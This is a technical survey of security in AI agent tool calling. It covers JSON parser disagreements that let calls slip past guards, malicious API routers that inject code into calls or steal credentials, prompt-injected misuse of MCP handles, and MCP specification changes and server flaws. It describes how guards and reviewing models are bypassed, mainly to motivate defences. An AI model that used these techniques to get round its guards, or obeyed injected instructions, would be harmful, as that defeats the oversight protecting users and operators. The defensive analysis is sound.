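The advisories describe individual failures but don't show how common disagreement is. To measure that, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave the same bytes to twelve parser configurations and five schema validators. They used real components at fixed versions, except for two set-ups that isolated a single behaviour.

When tested on 22 inputs with repeated or disguised field names, 43 of the 55 pairs of deployed parsers disagreed on at least one input. A disguised name differs from the real one only in its capitals or an added null character. No pair disagreed on ordinary inputs. The disagreements depended almost entirely on which copy of a repeated field a parser kept and which names it treated as the same. The programming language mattered less, since two decoders written in Go disagreed with each other.

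Two official MCP kits, which the paper does not name while reports to their maintainers are open, agreed on all 22 of these inputs. On a second set, which tested types, they disagreed on 21 of 22, with one kit accepting the input and the other rejecting it. Most of the inputs in that set were very large integers, so the count mainly reflects one difference tested many times. Rejection is often the safe result, but the difference matters when a guard has to enforce a numerical limit, because the guard may be unable to read a number that the executor accepts.

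Ordinary model output can cause disagreement too. The researchers collected 1,120 sets of arguments from six commercial models. When a tool had an optional field with a default, five of the six left the field out in all 40 calls. Components that fill in defaults then ended up with a different call than components that don't. OpenAI's strict mode avoided this by always producing complete calls.

Providers also differ on which schemas they accept. OpenAI's strict mode and Gemini both rejected every request whose schema used `oneOf`, a keyword that requires a value to fit exactly one of several descriptions. OpenAI's default mode accepted the same schema. An application whose tool schemas use `oneOf` may therefore have to rewrite them when it changes provider, or give up strict mode.

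The researchers collected schemas from 106 public MCP servers: the 100 most used in one registry, Smithery, and six official examples. Of 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 produced different results in different components. For 17 of these, some validators accepted the schema as valid and others rejected it, because versions of JSON Schema differ and almost no schema specified which version it used. For the other 541, the arguments the executor received depended on whether a component filled in defaults. Most of these differences are probably harmless, since a default often repeats what the tool would do anyway. More troubling, every schema accepted undeclared fields at the top level.

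None of the ten models tested wrote a repeated or disguised key into the call itself, even when a document prompted them to. The evidence is weaker for repeated keys than for disguised ones, because only three of the models were available through services that return the raw text. The services for the other seven parsed or rewrote the call first, which would have hidden a repeated key. On this limited evidence, someone who controls only a web page seems unable to make a model write an ambiguous call directly. However, a compromised gateway could change the call later, and models do copy unusual keys into strings that contain JSON, which some tools parse again.

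### Parsing the call once

Fixing one parser at a time is slow and can introduce a new disagreement, as the Go kit's replacement decoder did. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz propose removing the second reading altogether, with a design they call a shared parse:

1. A component waits until the whole call has arrived and parses it once. If the approved schema marks an argument as JSON text, the component parses that text too.
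2. It keeps only the fields in the approved schema, at every level, and fills in the defaults.
3. The guard checks the resulting object.
4. The executor runs that same object and never sees the original bytes.

In a single program, this takes little code:

```python
call = parse(original_bytes)
call = keep_approved_fields(call, approved_schema)
if guard_allows(call):
    run(call)
```

If the guard and the executor are separate programs, the guard has to send the call as bytes, which the executor parses again. To make sure both read the call the same way, the guard writes it in a canonical form, a fixed way of writing JSON. Each field appears once, no character is escaped unnecessarily, and every program can represent the numbers. The guard also seals the call and its identifier with a secret key that it shares with the executor. The executor checks the seal before it parses anything, so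 nobody in between can alter the call unnoticed.

In a shared parse, the guard checks the rewritten call, and only that call goes forward. The advice to Envoy's developers to avoid rewriting messages addressed a different order of steps, in which Envoy rewrote a message after another component had checked it, so the check applied to the old version.

The researchers compared the design with simpler defences on 7,412 inputs that they had generated to cause disagreement. With one particular guard and executor, these were the results:

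| Defence | Inputs that led to an action the guard had not approved |
|---|---|
| None | 361 |
| Strict validation against the schema | 352 |
| Guard parses once but forwards the original bytes | 361 |
| Shared parse | 0 |

Strict validation hardly helped because a validator checks only its own reading of a call against the schema, and the executor's different reading may fit the schema equally well. Forwarding the original bytes after checking them has the same weakness. Comparing the output of two parsers in the guard worked in some tests, but only when one of them shared the relevant quirk with the executor.

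The shared parse also let through all 1,120 ordinary model calls, adding the missing default to 200 of them. The same two researchers designed the inputs and the remedy, so other people may still find cases they missed. But if the original bytes are parsed only once, two parsers cannot disagree about them, whatever the input.

The design has several drawbacks. Someone has to keep an approved schema for every tool and update it when the tool changes. If a server starts to require a new field, calls to it will fail until somebody approves the field, although a visible failure is better than passing on data that the guard never checked. An operator must also mark which arguments contain JSON text. In the survey, 24 tools expected such text, but this was documented only in their descriptions, not in their schemas. Guards and executors in separate programs need a shared key, and the executor has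 to store used identifiers to reject exact copies of earlier calls. The prototype does not check types or handle schemas with `oneOf`.

People who approve calls need the same protection as automated guards. An approval window shows the call as one component parsed it. Showing the raw text instead would not help much, because a person can easily overlook a repeated field. The window should show the call that the executor will receive, and the audit log should record that same call. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also want MCP to require that every set of arguments have a single valid reading. Teleport, an access-control product, now matches argument names exactly, and ToolHive, which manages MCP servers, now rejects names that differ only in capitalization.

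### API routers that change or copy calls

Even if every component reads a call the same way, the call may not have been genuine when it arrived. Many agents reach their models through an API router, a gateway that offers many providers' models at a single address. Routers save developers from writing code for each format and can switch to another provider when one fails. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a large commercial service, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. LiteLLM, the leading open-source router, has more than 240 million downloads from one software library.

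Encryption does not protect a call from the router. The router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens another to the provider, so it handles every message as readable text, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains. It needs this access to translate formats. According to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), the router's operator could also swap in a cheaper model, change a response or invent usage figures while returning a normal-looking reply.

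In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested whether routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen routers touched cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key they had planted.

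The nine routers that altered calls make up about 2% of the sample. This rate probably doesn't apply to established services, because the sample came from resellers and free offers. It may be too low even for the sampled routers, since some altered calls only under certain conditions, which a short test would have missed. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes one that altered calls only after 50 earlier requests, and another that targeted sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking.

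An honest router can pass requests to a dishonest one, because routers often buy access from other routers. Only the first router in the chain is visible to the client. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays and found that strangers soon sent traffic through them. The traffic totaled about two billion tokens, exposed 99 credentials, and included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, Codex ran without a person approving its commands.

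A developer who runs a router on their own machines avoids some of these risks but still has to trust its code. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main index of Python packages. According to Fu and colleagues, these versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

When a router replaces a call before it reaches the client, every later component reads the same false call. A guard can still refuse a forbidden action, but it cannot detect whether an allowed call came from the model. Fu and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode against a simulated malicious router. Without extra protection, none of the four agents stopped any altered calls. Lists of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed responses helped only partly.

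Fu and colleagues conclude that providers need to guarantee the integrity of their output. A provider could sign each tool call so that the client could detect any change. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a summary of the router survey, says that no major provider does this and that none of the four agent frameworks surveyed checked response integrity.

Differences between formats make signatures harder to use. A signature covers exact bytes, so it stops matching when a router translates Anthropic's `tool_use` block into OpenAI's format. The router would have to send the original along with the translation, and the client would have to check the original and compare the two, which makes the router much less convenient. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside protected hardware that can prove to the client which program it is running. The router could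 then still translate, but the client would have to trust the hardware and someone would have to check the program. Developers who use only one provider can avoid the problem by connecting to it directly.

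## MCP as a common standard: shared flaws and shared fixes

Gateways have to translate because model providers never settled on one format, but most toolmakers have settled on MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP software kits a month, a fourfold increase within the year. Automated builds probably account for many of those downloads, so the figure is a poor count of users, but it does suggest that a single flaw in MCP, or a single fix, could spread widely.

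### Fewer adapters to write and review

Without a common layer, someone has to write an adapter for every pairing of a model format with a tool. For 5 formats and 20 tools:

```text
without a common layer:   5 × 20 = 100 adapters
with a common layer:      5 + 20 = 25 adapters
```

The 25 adapters are five translators between MCP and the model formats, plus 20 tool servers that use MCP. Each adapter parses arguments, converts types and escapes special characters, the same tasks that went wrong in vLLM's parsers and in agentgateway. A security team with a fixed budget could spend four times as long on each of 25 adapters as on each of 100.

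How much work MCP saves depends on the number of model formats and tools. A company with one model format and three tools needs three adapters without MCP and four components with it, although others may already have written most of those four.

A common standard also gives reviewers one document to read. If they find an ambiguity, the maintainers can settle it for everybody. Shared code has the same advantage. Once the maintainers of the MCP Go kit had fixed how it matched field names, any server using the kit could get the repair by updating one package.

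### The monoculture argument

The best-known case against everyone using the same software is *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a paper by Dan Geer and six other security specialists. They borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. Nearly all personal computers then ran Microsoft Windows, so an attack that worked on one would work on most others, and a worm could spread from machine to machine. The trade association that published the paper had long opposed Microsoft, but the argument doesn't depend on who made it.

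An invented example shows what diversity buys. Suppose that five formats have equal numbers of users, and that each has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. Compare this with a world in which everyone uses one format with the same 10% chance:

| Illustration, not measured data | Five formats, independent flaws | One format |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of users exposed | 10% | 10% |
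| Chance of a flaw in at least one format | 41% | 10% |
| Chance that everyone is exposed at once | 0.001% | 10% |

The last row is 0.1 to the fifth power. Diversity does not change the average exposure. It replaces a rare disaster with frequent smaller incidents, which is better if a failure everywhere at once does much more harm than five failures at different times. That seems likely for agents, since in a failure everywhere at once companies would have no unaffected format to switch to while they waited for a repair.

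The example favours diversity in one respect, because it leaves out the extra review a single format would get. If more reviewers cut that format's chance of a flaw from 10% to 4%, expected exposure would also fall to 4%. But attackers have more reason to study a format that everyone uses.

The figure of 0.001% also assumes that flaws are independent, which can be badly wrong. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than independence would predict, and eight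 failed together on two inputs. Different people tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

Even a modest chance of a shared mistake changes the result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all five teams make the same mistake, and that their separate mistakes bring each format's total chance of a flaw back to 10%. The chance that everyone is exposed at once is then just over 5%, about 5,000 times what it would be if the flaws were independent.

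Makers of tool-calling software can easily make the same errors because they use the same web protocols, often use the same libraries, and copy one another's conventions. For example, four gateways written in different languages failed to encode the same characters, and forged role markers transfer between model families with similar templates. Five formats would therefore probably give less protection than the table suggests.

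### Where a flaw can be

People often describe any vulnerability in MCP software as a flaw in MCP. The location matters because it determines how many users have the flaw and who can repair it:

| Location | Who has the flaw | What the repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | everyone who follows that revision | a new revision, new kits, then upgrades |
| Official kit | everyone who builds with that kit | a new version of the kit, then upgrades |
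| One server's code | that server's users | a change to that server |

The monoculture argument applies directly to the specification and the kits. A flaw in one server's code should affect only that server's users. But if many developers make the same mistake, users are as exposed as they would be with a flawed kit, and each server has to be fixed separately.

### Five revisions of MCP

MCP's treatment of authentication is the clearest example of a shared repair. The first version, from November 2024, had no framework for deciding who may use a remote server. Later revisions added one and then closed gaps in it:

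| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | a framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | clients must state which server an access token is for |
| November 2025 | clients can ask for extra permissions as they need them |
| July 2026 | clients check who issued an authorization code, and tie their credentials to the issuer |

OAuth is the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons. It lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. The program receives a token and sends it with each request.

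The June 2025 change addressed the risk that a malicious server obtains a token and tries to use it on another server. According to MCP's record of the revision, clients must name the intended server when they request a token. An honest server can then refuse a token meant for another server.

The July 2026 change concerns an earlier step, in which the client receives a short-lived code and exchanges it for a token. A client that deals with several authorization servers may send one server's code to another by mistake. Under the new rule, the client compares the issuer named in the response with the one it recorded at the start. The Model Context Protocol changelog requires clients to check the issuer if it is present but only recommends that authorization servers include it, so a client can't make the comparison when a server leaves it out.

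Security vendors sometimes credit the latest MCP revision with older changes. MCP began moving to OAuth 2.1 in its March 2025 revision, as Model Context Protocol's list of changes shows, but *The New MCP Specification* (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri) lists strict OAuth 2.1 requirements among the July 2026 improvements.

An authorization framework protects a server only if the operator turns it on. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) notes that MCP requires no authentication by default and cites a scan by the internet-mapping company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April 2026. The count doesn't distinguish services that require a login from those that don't.

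Some fixes concern formats more directly. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that validators disagreed on whether some schemas were valid, because almost none of the schemas specified a version of JSON Schema. MCP's November 2025 revision made version 2020-12 the default. Its July 2026 revision then allowed tool schemas to use any keyword from that version, including `oneOf`, which OpenAI's strict mode and Gemini rejected in the same researchers' tests. A server can therefore follow MCP exactly and still declare a tool that a provider won't accept.

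### What the July 2026 revision removed

The revision of 28 July 2026 made larger changes. It removed the handshake that opened each connection and the session identifier that a remote server could then give the client to send with every later request. Each request now includes its protocol version and a description of the client's capabilities.

The maintainers made this change mainly to help servers scale. According to their post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), operators previously had to share stored sessions between machines or keep sending each client to the same machine. Now any copy of a server can answer any request.

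Removing sessions also removed the risk that someone could steal a session identifier and pose as the user it belonged to. Zavodchik and his co-authors list this attack among those the revision eliminates.

Another change allows a server to make requests only in reply to a call from the client. Previously, it could send the client a request at any time, for example to ask the user a question. Now, if a tool needs permission to delete report.txt, the server returns a result marked `input_required` with its question. The host asks the user, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. A compromised server can no longer choose when to interrupt, but it can still put a misleading question in its reply to an ordinary call.

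The revision also deprecates sampling, which Maloyan and Namiot criticised because it let servers present their own text as the user's. Sampling still works, so hosts that support it keep the weakness for now. The maintainers advise server developers to call a model provider's API directly instead.

### What developers now have to do themselves

Many tools still have to remember something between calls. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post recommends that the server create a handle, a short string that stands for the stored state. For example, a file server might have a tool that opens a folder and returns a handle, which the model passes to `read_file` as an argument. The maintainers found that this worked better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another.

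The same visibility creates the risk. A handle is in the conversation, alongside web pages and the contents of report.txt, whereas a session identifier travelled in a message header that the model never saw. Kale warns that an injected instruction could get the model to reveal a handle to an attacker or to use one that the attacker supplied. An attacker could also simply guess a handle if the server makes them predictable.

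The defence is to treat the handle as a name for the state and never as proof of the right to use it. The server checks the owner on every call:

```python
folder = folders.get(handle)
if folder is None or folder.owner != current_user:
    return error("Unknown folder")
```

Here `current_user` has to come from a verified access token rather than the descriptive fields that now accompany each request, because the client writes those fields and the protocol doesn't verify them. This check prevents another user from using a stolen handle. It doesn't stop an injected instruction from making the agent open the wrong one of the user's own folders, so the host still needs a guard against that.

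Some tools avoid stored state by giving the client a block of data to send back later. The server must then check that nobody has altered it, for instance by sealing the data with a secret key before sending it. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that the specification warns developers to do this but prescribes no method. They work for Akamai, which sells protection for such servers, but the criticism is fair. A session manager in an official kit only has to be implemented well once, whereas every author whose tools keep state has to implement handles well, which is how the same mistake ends up in many servers.

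Two optional extensions also need securing. MCP Apps lets servers supply interactive panels that the host displays. The host has to isolate these panels from the rest of the application, but a malicious server could still use one to request the user's password. The Tasks extension lets a client start a long job and disconnect, so a server that doesn't limit these jobs could run out of memory or processing time.

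### Headers and bodies that disagree

The July 2026 revision also requires remote clients to write some information twice. In the running example, a request now looks like this (shortened):

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_file

{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "read_file",
              "arguments": { "path": "report.txt" } } }
```

The headers repeat the method and the tool's name so that a gateway can route the request without parsing the JSON. A server can also mark some of a tool's arguments, such as a database's region, for copying into headers.

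Writing the name in both the header and the body means two components can read different names even if every parser works correctly. A gateway may check the name in the header while the server runs the tool named in the body, a mismatch like the one behind HTTP request smuggling. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the specification for remote servers, requires any server that processes the body to compare the two names and reject the request if they differ.

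Several rules deal with known causes of disagreement. Headers can carry only strings, true-or-false values, and whole numbers small enough for a floating-point format to store exactly. Header names are case-insensitive but JSON field names aren't, so a tool may not declare two headers whose names differ only in capitalization. Clients encode values that contain unusual characters, and servers must decode them before the comparison. A gateway that inspects names must decode them too, or its rules could miss an encoded name.

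A gateway that reads only headers relies on the server behind it to make the comparison, but older servers don't implement that rule. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers therefore recommends that gateways with header-based policies reject requests in older protocol versions. Gateways aren't required to do this, and a company midway through an upgrade may be reluctant to turn away its older clients.

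The maintainers' documents differ on how far to trust the headers. The release post says gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly", but the proposal forbids gateways and servers from treating header values as trusted input for security decisions. It requires them to check a customer number, for example, against the logged-in user's permissions. Operators should follow the proposal. A gateway can reasonably use a header to refuse a tool if every server behind it rejects mismatches, but a header cannot show that the user has a right to the data.

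Developers also have to choose carefully which arguments to copy into headers. Proxies and logging systems along the way can read the headers, so a password marked for copying could end up in several companies' logs.

### How quickly a change reaches everyone

The maintainers published the release candidate on 21 May 2026, almost ten weeks before the final version. They then issued test versions of the Python, TypeScript, Go and C# kits, according to Model Context Protocol's release page. All four kits supported the new revision on the day it came out. The Rust kit had test support, and the Ruby kit later reached full support and passed all the project's conformance tests.

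This is fast for a change that breaks existing software, but each developer still has to install the new kit and rewrite any code that depended on sessions. The release post counts kit downloads, including those of old versions, so it doesn't show how many servers have upgraded.

The same revision introduced a policy for retiring features, which MCP had handled poorly in the past. In March 2025, the maintainers added a way to send several requests in one message, then removed it three months later without warning. They also deprecated an old method of connecting to servers but set no date for its removal. Under the new policy, a deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months after the revision that deprecates it. Removal then requires a decision by the maintainers, so it may come much later. Sampling therefore cannot be removed before July 2027.

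The policy came too late for sessions, which the July revision removed outright. Kits can continue to support older revisions that include them.

The maintainers can shorten the wait to 90 days if nobody can fix a feature in place and it either has a published vulnerability or is already being exploited. Three months is a long time to leave a dangerous feature in a protocol, but removing it immediately would break every application that uses it. A hosted provider has an easier job because it can change the parser on its own servers without waiting for anyone.

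Some developers may never see the warnings. The official kits must mark deprecated features, but according to the policy, a developer who rarely upgrades could skip from a kit that predates the warning to one without the feature. Developers who wrote their own MCP software have to read the changelog to learn about deprecations.

### One request flaw in five servers

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in October that five organisations had corrected the same type of flaw in their servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. No update to MCP's kits would have fixed these flaws. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five.

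In server-side request forgery, a tool accepts a web address, or part of one, and the server fetches it without checking where it leads. The server often runs inside a company's network, so it can reach internal systems that an outsider cannot. Someone who can influence the agent, perhaps through text in a web page, may get the server to contact those systems.

Google's flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its MCP Toolbox for Databases. Its severity score is 8.0 out of 10 in the official advisory, CVE-2026-14540. The software didn't check the IP address behind a hostname, and it didn't restrict redirects, which send a program from one address to another. Google added lists of permitted and blocked address ranges, and a guard against hostnames that switch to a different IP address between the check and the request.

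JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the address against a list of permitted sites, but the other fetched any address it was given. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw came from the bank's changes rather than the shared code. Weaviate restricted one module's settings to Google's own hosts as its fix.

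Mohiuddin had argued in May that the cause was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake. The five cases fit that prediction, but they don't show how common the flaw is, because one person went looking for it and the report doesn't count the servers without it. Google's case has a public advisory, while the details of the others come mostly from Mohiuddin.

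MCP is also unlikely to be the structural cause. Web developers were letting servers fetch unchecked addresses long before AI agents, and a function declared through OpenAI's API could do so as easily. MCP probably makes the consequences worse, because it encourages companies to build servers that sit close to internal data and take their arguments from a model that reads strangers' text. The repeated mistake resembles Knight and Leveson's result, in which separate teams made errors at the same difficult point.

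Other old mistakes have reappeared in MCP servers. Akamai researchers examined MCP servers for three databases, Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS, and found SQL injection flaws, missing authentication and data open to anyone. The Pinot flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Parameterised queries were an established fix for SQL injection decades before MCP.

Anthropic's own example server for Git, the version-control system, also had flaws. CloudTweaks (2026) describes one that let attackers overwrite files and another that let them bypass the limit on which folders the server could use. Anthropic accepted the reports in September 2025 and has since issued fixes. Developers copy example servers, so a flaw in one can spread even though the specification doesn't require it, and updates to the original don't reach the copies.

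Better rules in the specification would help only if developers follow them. The specification already requires servers to validate inputs and reject mismatched headers, so *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, goes too far in stating that MCP defines no binding security requirements. MCP's security specifications also require protection against forged requests when software looks up authorization servers. According to Rapid7, a security library for Spring AI, a framework for Java developers, lacked this protection. Version 0.1.9 added it, fixing the fault for every application that upgraded.

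### OX Security and the command that starts a server

In April 2026, a report from the security company OX Security led to a dispute over whether a flaw belonged to MCP or to the applications built on it. A host reaches a remote MCP server through web requests, but it starts a local server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly. The application's settings contain the command that starts the program, and the official kits run that command.

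OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw in MCP's architecture. An outsider who can change the settings can choose the command, and so run any program on the machine. OX found applications that let users edit these settings through a web page, sometimes without logging in. OX lists ten vulnerabilities, three of which the products' developers had already patched, in LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT.

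OX estimates that the flaw affects up to 200,000 servers and software with more than 150 million downloads. But these numbers measure how widely people use MCP's kits, and only applications that let outsiders control the start command are vulnerable. OX also sells products that detect the flaw.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* also reports. OX says Anthropic considers the design a secure default and holds developers responsible for sanitising the input. The Model Context Protocol security policy similarly does not count attacks between a client and a server on the same machine as vulnerabilities, since both programs may run with the same privileges.

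Another security company, ARMO, sided with the maintainers. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* summarises ARMO's view that starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing a software package. The newsletter disagrees, arguing that designers bear some responsibility when the same vulnerability keeps appearing in products that follow their default.

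The maintainers have the stronger argument about where the flaw is. The feature exists to start programs, whereas vLLM's Qwen3-Coder parser had no need to run arguments as code. The vulnerability arises when an application passes an outsider's text to that feature. Like the request flaw, this is a mistake that many authors repeat.

But the maintainers can still make a repeated mistake less likely, and OX's suggestions for doing so deserve more attention than its headline. OX proposes that the kits start only servers described in an approved manifest, or only commands on a permitted list. Every application that uses the kits could then get a safer default by upgrading. The list would need careful design, because in one of OX's ten cases the researchers got around a product's permitted list through the commands' arguments. Either change would also inconvenience developers who have good reasons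 to start unusual programs, but they could turn the protection off, which is safer than expecting everyone else to add it.

### Who decides what goes into MCP

OX addressed its demands to Anthropic, but Anthropic no longer owns MCP alone. In December 2025 it gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and Block within the Linux Foundation. The November 2025 revision had already formalized the project's governance. Core Maintainers decide on proposals, which the project publishes with their reasoning, and a smaller group of Lead Maintainers can veto the decisions.

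Publishing the reasoning behind MCP helps security because anyone can read why the designers allowed headers to repeat the body and which risks they foresaw, whereas outsiders can't inspect the templates and parsers that hosted providers use. The drawback is that one group's judgement about what counts as a vulnerability applies to everyone. The project also has a security interest group which, according to its Model Context Protocol page, writes guidance, helps researchers get their reports to the right maintainers, and works with outside bodies such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws.

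### A standard for the model's side

MCP does not standardise the exchange between application and model, which remains as varied as before. The main attempt to standardise it is Open Responses, a specification that OpenAI published in January 2026 with support from Hugging Face and others. It builds on OpenAI's Responses API and defines a format for requests, tool calls and results that other providers can adopt.

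Wide adoption of a common standard would remove much of the translation that gateways do. It might also make signed tool calls practical, because a router with nothing to translate could pass on the provider's exact bytes, and the client could check the signature against them. The specification would also be a good place to require providers to compare each tool name with the declared list, the check that Czapla found missing.

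Like today's hosted APIs, Open Responses covers only the JSON that the application sends and receives. Chat templates, reserved tokens and tool-call parsers are still used underneath. For example, vLLM already presents every model through OpenAI's format but still needs separate parsers for different model families. Those parsers would become unnecessary only if model makers agreed on how models write tool calls. Existing models would need retraining, and attackers could then use one set of forged markers against every model that adopted the new template.
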